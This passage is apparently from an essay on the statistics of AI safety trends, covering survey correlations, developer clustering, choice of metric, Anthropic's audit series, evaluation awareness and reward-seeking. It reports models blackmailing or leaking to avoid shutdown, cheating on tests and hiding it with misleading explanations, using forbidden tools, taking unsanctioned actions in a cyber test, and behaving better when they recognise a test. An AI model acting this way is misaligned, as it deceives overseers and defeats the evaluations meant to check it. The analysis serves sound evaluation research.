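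The correlation between capability and misalignment safety matters most for safety trends. It was −0.44, suggesting that more capable models blackmailed or leaked more often. The paper's interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the models, was −0.85 to +0.09, so it included zero. With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, with an interval of −0.54 to +0.22.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the relation weakened in newer models. The estimated change of 0.27 has a 95 percent interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no change. A survey with 21 old models and 19 new ones has 80 percent power to detect only very large changes, such as one from −0.44 to about +0.45. The new mix of developers alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers drew groups of 21 models from the larger panel, each with the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was −0.17.

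The 19 new models came in two batches, with a correlation of +0.54 in the batch of six and +0.01 in the batch of 13. Someone who had tested only the six could have reported that more capable models are safer, the opposite of what the original 21 suggested.

### More prompts would not have helped

Within-model noise explains very little of this instability. On the misalignment test, the typical standard error of a model's score was 4 percentage points, while the standard deviation between models was 26 points, so noise made up only about 2 percent of the variance. Removing it would have changed the correlation from −0.44 to about −0.45. On most of the other tests, the order of the models barely changed when the researchers resampled the items.

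New scenarios could have helped a little more than extra runs of the old ones, because the blackmail and leaking scenarios agree only moderately. If their disagreement is all measurement error, correcting for it would change −0.44 to about −0.53, which is still a small adjustment compared with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09. Ten times as many prompts would barely have changed the minimum detectable correlation of 0.62 at 18 models.

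These calculations don't cover every kind of noise. The researchers ran each model only once on each test, through a service that may have switched between versions of a model. They also planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before, which makes it harder to interpret a p-value from any single stage.

Before testing the batch of 13, the researchers wrote down a prediction that the correlation in the full panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. Nobody outside the project can confirm when they wrote the prediction. The full panel also includes the 21 models that prompted it, so it isn't an independent test. The researchers acknowledge all of this and call their analyses exploratory.

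### Several models from one developer

The intervals above treat models as independent, but models from the same developer tend to have similar safety scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, three models with nearly the same capability score had very different misalignment scores. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99 percent of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 percent. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in misalignment rankings and more than half in jailbreak rankings.

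The design effect that applies to related prompts also applies to related models. Suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and safety scores from the same developer's models have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5, so the panel estimates average model safety about as precisely as 20/2.5, or 8, unrelated models would. The audit's original 22 models included six from OpenAI and only one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. With the same assumed correlation, they would be equivalent to about 10 unrelated models.

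For a slope, the loss also depends on how capability varies within developers. With equal numbers of models per developer, the design effect is approximately

1 + (m − 1) × ρ(safety) × ρ(capability)

where m is the number of models per developer, ρ(safety) is the within-developer correlation in distance from the trend line, and ρ(capability) is the within-developer correlation in capability. If both are 0.5, the design effect is 1.75 and the 20 models are worth about 11. This is the case to worry about, in which one company makes strong, safe models and another makes weak, unsafe ones. The line then mostly compares two companies.

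If every developer instead has models at all levels of capability, the loss disappears, because differences between developers move whole groups of points up or down without tilting the line. In the most favourable case, every developer's models have the same average capability, so ρ(capability) is −1/3 and the design effect is 0.5. The 20 models would then give as precise an estimate of the slope as 40 unrelated ones.

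That calculation assumes capability has the same effect at every company, which the audit gives some reason to doubt. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was +0.59 among eight OpenAI models and +0.71 among five from Anthropic, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. None of these is significant on its own, and the average over six developers was −0.14. The differences may be due to chance, but the data don't show a common slope.

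Resampling by developer can account for this dependence in a confidence interval. The analyst draws developers at random with replacement, so some may count more than once and others not at all. The analyst then takes all the models from each developer drawn and recomputes the correlation. After many repetitions, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. With eight developers there are only 6,435 different combinations, so a computer can work through all of them.

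The audit's strongest result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety, after adjusting for capability, among 19 models from eight developers. Fisher's formula, which treats the models as unrelated, gives an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling by developer, which allows for similarities among a developer's models, widens it to 0.17 to 0.97. The whole interval is still above zero, but the correlation could be quite weak. A positive correlation is also unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests.

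Two of the 21 models had no AgentHarm score because they never completed a valid run. When the researchers assumed that both would have scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation fell to +0.46 and the interval widened to between −0.22 and +0.90, so even the sign of the correlation was uncertain.

Even an interval from resampling developers can be too narrow. Eight developers give only a rough idea of how much developers differ, and resampling cannot represent a company that wasn't in the survey. The audit treats its developer intervals as descriptions, not formal tests. Leaving out one developer at a time is a useful additional check. For the apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, the correlation among 18 models was +0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer the researchers left out.

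### Pooling models and languages

An analyst can make a small sample of models look large by counting each model several times. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages, with 450 harmful prompts per language written around local laws, institutions and companies. It also tested each model's knowledge with 500 questions per language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. This produced 100 pairs of scores, one for each model in each language. Across these pairs, knowledge had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, which suggests that models are safer where they know more.

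If the 100 pairs were independent, a correlation as strong as −0.47 would arise by chance less than once in a million studies. But the pairs come from only ten models and ten languages, and among ten independent points the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.17.

The pooled correlation also mixes several different comparisons. Some models are better than others at everything, and some languages are easier than others for every model. To remove both kinds of difference, an analyst can compute

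adjusted score = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

for knowledge and for attack success, and then correlate the adjusted scores. The result shows whether a model is safer in the languages where it does unusually well, given its own general level and the general difficulty of the language. Choi and colleagues found that the correlation dropped from −0.47 to −0.03.

Very little of the pooled correlation therefore came from models being safer in the languages they know best. English may account for part of it. Across the ten language averages, the correlation between knowledge and attack success is about −0.43, but without English it is about −0.05. English has the highest knowledge score and the lowest attack success rate, possibly because developers do most of their safety training in English.

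Subtracting each model's average removes the differences between models that a safety trend describes, so the adjusted correlation doesn't show that more capable models are no safer. Studying those differences requires comparing the ten models with one another, which leaves ten data points. Reporting the −0.47 as evidence from 100 observations therefore greatly overstates the survey's precision.

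A few extreme models can also produce a correlation. Choi and colleagues measured how often each model noticed a culturally offensive detail hidden in an ordinary request. Across the ten models, this awareness correlated with attack success at −0.74 (p = 0.014), so models that resisted attacks also seemed to be more culturally aware. Among the seven models whose weights are not public, the correlation was only −0.27 and not significant.

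Most of the difference comes from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Attacks on these two succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and both detected fewer than 15 percent of the offensive details. Removing only these two from the ten models also gives a correlation of about −0.27. Choi and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should report the two scores separately. But the smaller panel doesn't show that closed models lack the relation, since a correlation of −0.27 across seven models has a confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.61.

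### The choice of safety score

Two reasonable scores for the same safety property can lead to very different conclusions about a trend. Ren and colleagues found an extreme case in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 for another measure, RMS calibration error.

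The difference arises because a model's Brier score improves both when its stated confidence better matches its accuracy and when it answers more questions correctly. RMS calibration error measures only the match between confidence and accuracy, so a weak model can do well if its confidence is suitably low. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score suitable for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays about the same, but misleading for comparing different models.

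R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the choice of metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* scored the same answers from 20 models in several ways and compared each score with MMLU. The correlation was +0.16 for specificity (the share of safe episodes that a model labels safe), +0.40 for recall (the share of unsafe episodes that it catches) and +0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the two). It was +0.76 for F1, the benchmark's official score, which combines recall with the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. An analyst using F1 would report that more capable models are much better at recognising danger, while one using specificity would report almost no relation.

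F1 also rewards a model for labeling every episode unsafe. About 53 percent of the episodes are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe episodes to some degree.

Weak models may also avoid harm only because they fail at the task. AgentHarm counts an unsuccessful attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score, so part of its apparent safety may be due to incompetence. A more capable successor that made the same attempts and succeeded would look less safe, even if it were no more willing to do harm.

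InjecAgent shows how much the treatment of invalid outputs can affect safety scores. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases. Its safety score is 32 percent if the analyst drops the invalid cases, 74 percent if they count as safe and 12 percent if they count as successful attacks. The stronger o3-mini had no invalid cases and scored 87 percent by every rule, so its lead over Llama is 55, 14 or 75 points depending on the rule. More capable models produced valid output more often, so the choice of rule affects the whole trend.

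Choi and colleagues dealt with this by counting irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Attacks on the small French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8 percent of the time, but 63 percent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29 percent were refusals. A chart of attack success alone would make the model's low capability look like an advantage. The percentages exclude the many prompts that were too long for its context window.

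A model's position on a safety trend can also depend heavily on which test condition the analyst plots. *PropensityBench* gives an agent a task that it can complete only with a forbidden tool, because the permitted one always returns an error, and then sends it increasingly urgent messages. Without those messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7 percent of scenarios, the third-lowest rate of 12 models. With them, its rate was 77.8 percent, the second highest.

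Reporting several scores lets readers see how a survey's findings depend on the choice of score. Researchers who report only one should explain why it fits their claim, and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

### What a correlation near zero rules out

*PropensityBench* measured its 12 models precisely. It tested each one on 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure and ran the evaluation three times. Under pressure, the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool ranged from 10.5 percent for o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard deviation of this share was about 27 points between models and at most 1.2 points between runs of the same model.

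With only 12 models, though, the correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety has a 95 percent interval from about −0.50 to +0.64. That is too wide to support the paper's conclusion that the two are largely decoupled. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the correlation, which is positive with unsafe choices in the chart's caption but positive with safety in the text. The mistake hardly matters, because the interval includes moderately strong correlations in both directions whichever version is right.

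Even a weak correlation could be important because the models differ so much. If the true correlation were 0.3, a model one standard deviation above average in capability would typically differ from one a standard deviation below by about 16 percentage points in its rate of unsafe choices. A survey of 12 models would detect a correlation of that size only about 15 percent of the time.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* has a similar limitation. Its simulated vending businesses exchanged 2,583 emails in 20 one-year simulations, and the study's main grader labelled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. Across 12 models, misalignment had a rank correlation of −0.07 with the profit each model made when running a business without competitors (p = 0.83, interval from about −0.62 to +0.52).

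The p-value of 0.83 does little to distinguish no correlation from a true correlation of 0.3, which would also produce estimates near zero quite often. It doesn't mean there is an 83 percent chance of no relation.

The commerce study also has a dependence between models that resampling by developer would not capture. Four models typically competed in each simulation, and a model that received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending a misaligned reply. A model's measured rate therefore depends partly on its competitors, and two models that often met may have similar rates as a result. The study's analysis of replies accounts for the grouping of emails by simulation, but a simple correlation across 12 models does not.

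To show that a correlation is negligible, an analyst has to choose the smallest one that would matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If that threshold is 0.3, the analyst would need about 92 unrelated models for 80 percent power, even if the true correlation were zero. No survey described here has half that many. The analyst couldn't simply add the surveys' models together, because the surveys measure different behaviours and often test models from the same few companies.

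In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, capability correlated with success on customer-service tasks among 20 models, as one would expect (r = +0.60, p = 0.005). The capability score was therefore good enough, and the panel varied enough, to reveal a strong relation. This makes it less likely that the same panel missed a strong positive relation between capability and misalignment safety, but it is only slight evidence against a weak one.

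Comparing two correlations on the same models can give a clearer answer than testing either one against zero. Among those 20 models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference was −1.00 (interval −1.48 to −0.49), and it remained clearly negative when the researchers resampled by developer. The panel therefore shows that the more capable models' advantage in completing tasks didn't extend to this kind of safety, although it can't show whether they were more or less likely to blackmail and leak.

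## Comparisons of successive model releases

Surveys mix models from many developers, while developers more often compare a new model with their own earlier ones on the same test. These comparisons usually cover only a few models but can include thousands of runs on each. They can therefore show quite clearly that one model behaves better than another, though they provide much less evidence about why.

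### Leike's argument

The most prominent comparison of this kind is in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), where Jan Leike of Anthropic argued that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence was an automated audit. An auditing agent, itself a language model, receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people, and tries to make the target model misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the transcript.

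On this audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much more aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. Leike gives no scores, sample sizes or intervals for these five models.

In its later audits, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model, using about 1,150 scenarios, and scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. For a model that misbehaved in 10 percent of sessions, the standard error would be 0.6 points if the two sessions on each scenario were independent, and 0.9 points if they always gave the same result. Even with the larger error, the audit would have about 80 percent power to detect a difference of 3.5 points between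 two models.

The number of models is a much tighter limit. Leike's series has four Anthropic models, two of which came out on the same day. If safety were unrelated to release date, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that the newest model scored best and the second-newest scored second best. Including the opposite order gives a two-sided p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17.

A fitted trend also depends on where the series starts. Leike recalls that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception, o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests. These results made him nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo, which he says didn't age well. A trend fitted that spring would probably have predicted that models would keep getting worse. A series that starts with unusually bad results also tends to improve by chance alone, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

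### What two models can establish

An audit can still show that Opus 4.5 behaves better than Opus 4 without data from a third model. If one model misbehaved in 20 percent of 2,300 sessions and another in 10 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 13 percentage points, even if sessions on the same scenario always had the same outcome.

The evaluator has to test both models in the same way, which is harder with an auditing agent than with fixed prompts. Anthropic's agent can invent user messages and tool results, write part of the target's reply, and rewind a conversation to try another approach, so a better agent will find more failures. If a developer upgrades the agent or the judge between releases, it has to audit the old model again before comparing the two. The conversations also differ between models, even when the scenario is the same, so comparing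 results scenario by scenario removes less noise than it would with identical prompts.

AISI's trends report compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for the other. AISI limits the claim to "certain models and categories of harmful requests". The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more positive, saying that "huge strides are being made", though it adds that every system tested remains vulnerable.

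AISI's summary gives the ratio without an interval. The uncertainty depends on how many separate searches the ratio is based on. If there was one successful search per model, and success was equally likely at every moment of the search, a measured ratio of 40 would have a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 1,560. With five searches per model, the interval would be about 11 to 149. Real search times probably vary less than this assumption implies, because experts work through methods they already know, so the actual uncertainty may be smaller.

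Even an exact ratio between these two models wouldn't give a rate of progress. A line through them implies that the time needed doubles every five weeks and rises 1,600-fold in a year, which is implausible. AISI says its report should not be read as a forecast. In the same report, capability explained very little of the variation in attack resistance, so the gap probably depends more on how much work went into each model's safeguards.

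Many of AISI's capability charts plot the best result so far, so their lines can level off but never fall. A chart of safeguards plotted the same way would show progress whenever one developer set a record, even if most new models were no safer than old ones.

### The series since January

Anthropic has released many models since Leike's essay, and its system cards continue the series. The audit results, as rankings, are these:

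| Model | Reported result on Anthropic's audit |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | better than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview | better than earlier models on nearly all safety measures |
| Opus 5 | best to date, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, slightly behind Opus 5 |

*Overview*, a companion to the summary of the audit, reports that Mythos Preview improved on nearly all of about 30 measures, often by a large amount. These improvements aren't independent evidence, because the judge scores every measure on the same sessions. Any general change in the model's manner, including more caution when it suspects a test, could improve all the scores together. Despite the better scores, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for any earlier model.

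Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it sounds, because the newest of four models would have the best score one time in four even if safety varied randomly from one release to the next.

Mythos 5.1, released after Opus 5, is an exception to the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model at its release in September, but *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, places it slightly behind Opus 5 on the audit. In the table's last two rows, the newer model does better in five of six comparisons. These are weaker evidence of a trend than six independent comparisons would be, because they involve only two new models, each measured against largely the same older ones.

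OpenAI's releases don't show steady improvement either. GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on Leike's audit. Later, METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes. OpenAI's large comparison of Sol with GPT-6 Astra is precise, but it probably overstates how fast OpenAI's models are improving in general, because Sol had done unusually badly on at least one other test.

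### Capability, time and safety training

A newer model usually differs from an older one in several ways at once. It is more capable, the developer has had more time to learn from mistakes, and it has had different safety training. An analyst who wanted to separate these effects would have to fit something like

failure rate = a + b × capability + c × time + d × safety training + u + e

where u and e are the between-model variation and within-model noise from before. Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a month and the failure rate falls by 2 points a month. Capability could be responsible for the whole decline, so that b is −2 and c is 0. But the data fit equally well if each unit of capability adds 1 point and each month of other progress removes 3. No number of prompts can tell these explanations apart.

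The two explanations make very different predictions about a sudden jump in capability. If the next model arrives a month later and is 5 units more capable, the first predicts that its failure rate will fall by 10 points, and the second predicts that it will rise by 2 points.

In real data, capability and time don't match exactly, but they come close. If their correlation across the models is 0.95, the variance of the estimated effect of capability is about ten times as large as if they were unrelated, because it is multiplied by

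1 / (1 − r²)

where r is that correlation. The analyst would need about ten times as many models to make up for it. With only four models, estimating the height of the line and the effects of capability and time leaves one degree of freedom, and the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 12.7. Adding safety training leaves none. The equation then fits the four models perfectly whatever their failure rates are.

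Leike's essay contains better evidence on whether capability determines alignment than the series of releases does. Early versions of Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and Anthropic removed most of the deception before release. Those versions were presumably about as capable as the released model, so safety training must explain most of the difference. Leike also writes in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart and agentic. If so, capability alone doesn't determine how aligned a model is.

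Leike argues that developers can manage misalignment while they scale up reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards successful outputs. This differs from Barak's observation that more capable models are also more aligned, because developers could manage misalignment in every release even if greater capability in itself made models more dangerous. In that case, the forecast for the next model would depend on whether safety training keeps up.

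### Training guided by the test

Leike says the audit has been quite useful in guiding Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment. This is a sensible use, but it makes the audit less reliable as a measure of that work's results.

Selection can make a new release look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good training recipes and releases the version with the best audit score. If each score has a standard error of 0.9 points, the released version will on average appear about 1.4 points safer than it is. An evaluator can remove this bias by auditing the chosen version again with new sessions and scenarios. Making the original audits larger also reduces the bias.

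Training that improves behaviour mainly in situations like the tested ones is harder to deal with. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time, both in the audit's kinds of scenario and elsewhere, and further training reduces the failure rate to 2 percent in the audit and 8 percent elsewhere. The audit would show failures falling by four-fifths, while users might see them fall by only one-fifth. Running more sessions of the same kinds would measure the 2 percent more precisely but would not measure the 8 percent. An independent group could check whether the improvement extends beyond the audit by writing unfamiliar scenarios after training has finished and testing both the old and new models on them.

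### Leike's supporting evidence

Leike says that the audit results agree with progress on fixed sets of test questions, with anecdotes and with users' impressions. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of the judge model produced the whole improvement. But all this evidence concerns the same releases, so the effect of capability is still just as hard to separate from those of time and safety training. Users' impressions also vary, and Greenblatt's were much less favourable. Outside tests such as Gray Swan's, which found less cheating by Opus 5.5 than by Opus 5, are a more useful check because the developer didn't design them.

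AISI provided another outside check in August 2026, when it reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a Wilson interval from 11 to 35 percent).

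Such a result shows that a model from a line with steadily improving audit scores could misbehave often in a setting that mattered. It can't refute Leike's series, which ended two model generations earlier, and on its own it doesn't show that Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors. But it suggests that a few dozen runs in an unfamiliar setting can be more informative than thousands more sessions in a familiar one. Anthropic's September system card raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

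Leike also argues that simple interventions work very well. Anthropic used new training examples and reward data to address agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The rate of such behavior fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This is good evidence that training can remove a known problem, at least in tests like those that revealed it. It doesn't show whether the same training prevents problems that nobody has thought to test for.

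### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in an audit because it recognises the audit. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests, and recognition prevents a share s of the failures that would otherwise occur. If its failure rate is f when it doesn't suspect a test, the evaluator will measure

measured rate = f × (1 − q × s)

provided that the model recognises tempting scenarios no more often than others. Take five successive models that all have a true failure rate of 10 percent, and let recognition prevent 80 percent of failures. If the models recognise 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of tests, their measured failure rates are 9.2, 7.6, 6.0, 4.4 and 2.8 percent. They fall in a perfectly straight line although nothing has improved. Because the error grows with capability, a larger audit only narrows the interval around the wrong slope.

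There is reason to think the error does grow. OpenAI says that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Its examples include Sonnet 4.5, the first model in Leike's series to show an improvement. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also describes more signs of awareness in Sonnet 4.5. He thought they came mostly from its alignment training. If so, the training that makes a model safer can also make tests of that same release less trustworthy.

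Leike replies that Anthropic's researchers estimated how much test awareness affected the results, using methods that examine a model's internal workings. They also found and removed a dataset that had caused a lot of awareness in Opus 4.5. The final model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, reducing it should have raised the measured rate, so this is evidence against the worry, though not conclusive, because other parts of the training may have changed in the meantime. Leike concludes that awareness has a minor effect compared with the progress made, but says he can't speak for other companies' models.

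More recent models may be different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring above a threshold was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 7-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be statistically significant with as few as 500 transcripts per model. However, four models are a weak basis for a trend in awareness, as they are for a trend in safety.

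As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The formula gives a rough limit. If recognition prevented every failure in both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rise from 32 to 43 percent would reduce the measured failure rate by about 16 percent without any real improvement, which is too little to explain a fall by half. This limit assumes that the judge found all the awareness that mattered and that the two models react to recognition in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

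### A test of one added sentence

In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested how models react when told outright. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to offer a tempting way to cheat. In one condition the prompt began with an extra sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rates were as follows:

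| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The chart in the post shows 95 percent intervals. The important comparison is between the two models' changes, since a sentence that affected both models equally would not change the shape of a trend. For the 23-point difference between those changes to be significant, each of the four conditions needs about 57 independent runs, and 80 percent power would take about 116. The more eye-catching result, Fable 5.2's drop from 34 to 7 percent, needs about 31 runs per condition for the same power, just over a quarter as many.

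An evaluator who used the bare prompt would report that Fable improved by 23 points between versions. One who included the added sentence would report 46 points, twice as much. Both comparisons are valid, since each tests the two models in the same way.

The bare prompt may also overstate the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could recognise some honeypots without help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the awareness figures for Mythos offer a rough guide. Suppose that each Fable version recognised the honeypot as often as its Mythos counterpart's audits showed awareness, and then behaved as it did when told. Its cheating rate when it suspected nothing would be

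(rate without the sentence − q × rate with it) / (1 − q)

That gives about 59 percent for Fable 5.1 and 54 percent for Fable 5.2, an improvement of only 5 points. The awareness figures come from different tests, and working out that a task is a test may affect a model differently from being told. The calculation shows how much of the improvement could be an illusion, but the share that actually is one may be much smaller.

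The post describes its couple of days' work as very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only the sentence that had seemed most telling in earlier work, and called that sentence very obvious and unlike anything a model would normally see. The original title described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts about that interpretation.

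Further evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 still cheats. On a benchmark that peralice and colleagues at Goodhart Labs are building, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Peralice at first mistook several of these cheats for grader errors because Fable's explanations were convincing, but the explanations misstated what the code did. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. Peralice's impression was that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it has changed greatly only on tests of a recognisable kind. That impression rests partly on a single task, so it needs a larger test.

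### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can also score well because it aims for its grader's approval, which Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developers intend, so a safety test can't distinguish the two, however many prompts it has.

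The researchers change what a model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores the grader's preferences, believing that the grader favours completion shouldn't make it break more promises.

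The researchers applied this to an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They estimated each rate from about 300 runs and report 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| What the model believes the grader rewards | Promises broken, early checkpoint | Promises broken, late checkpoint |
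|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In the row for honesty, dishonesty fell by more than half during training. The decline is about five standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet the late checkpoint was far more willing to break its promise when it believed that the grader wanted it to, which an evaluator who saw only the honesty row would miss. Safety tests that models expect to reward honesty resemble that row, so a trend fitted to them could show steady improvement while reward-seeking grew.

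At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more meaningful than either rate alone. The honesty experiment also has only two checkpoints, so it can't establish a trend on its own.

Højmark and colleagues have somewhat broader evidence from programming style. They taught models that the grader and another authority, such as users, preferred opposite conventions, for example single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference increasingly often, but their choices between other authorities changed little. The effect's strength varied across tests, and all the checkpoints came from one training run. The results therefore show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not that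 it has grown from one released model to the next. Testing that would require training two altered copies of every model in the series, which outside evaluators can rarely do with frontier models.

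## Controlled comparisons within one model family

Successive releases differ in capability, date and safety training at once. To try to isolate one of these influences, an evaluator can use a size ladder, which is a set of models from one family that differ in size but share, as nearly as possible, the same data and training recipe. The evaluator runs the same safety test on every model and looks for a steady change from the smallest to the largest.

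### How a ladder gains power

Comparing different sizes of model within one family removes much of the variation that comes from comparing different developers. The data, refusal rules and safety training are roughly the same for every size, so they shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

In the earlier example, equally capable models typically lay 5 points from the trend line, and a five-model study needed a fall of about 28 points to detect a trend. If models of one family lie only 1.3 points from their own line, with 1.5 points of prompt-sampling error, the total scatter is 2.0 points instead of 5.2. The required fall is then about 11 points. A study of unrelated models would need about 34 of them to estimate the slope as precisely.

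A comparison of only three model sizes still has low statistical power, since it could detect only a fall of about 46 points or more. The fitted slope also describes only one model family, however many sizes are compared.

### The early ladders

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) tested four types of model at each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters): a plain language model, a model prompted to be helpful and harmless, a model that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful, and a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a preference model, which has learned from people's judgements. A total of 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers, with at least 1,151 for each of the 12 combinations of size and type.

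Harmful outputs were harder to elicit from larger RLHF models, while the other three series of models showed no trend with size. This suggests that size helped only in combination with RLHF, a pattern that would be hard to detect in a survey of 12 unrelated models.

But the trend appeared only in the preference model's harmlessness scores, which RLHF trains a model to raise. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement would shrink a real trend in the ratings but shouldn't hide a large one over thousands of attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that larger models learned to satisfy the preference model than that people found them safer.

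In the same year, Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test questions. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models are more sycophantic, meaning that they repeat a user's preferred answer more often. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used three of these tests on Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Each test had 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 points, which is too small for the choice of questions to explain either increase.

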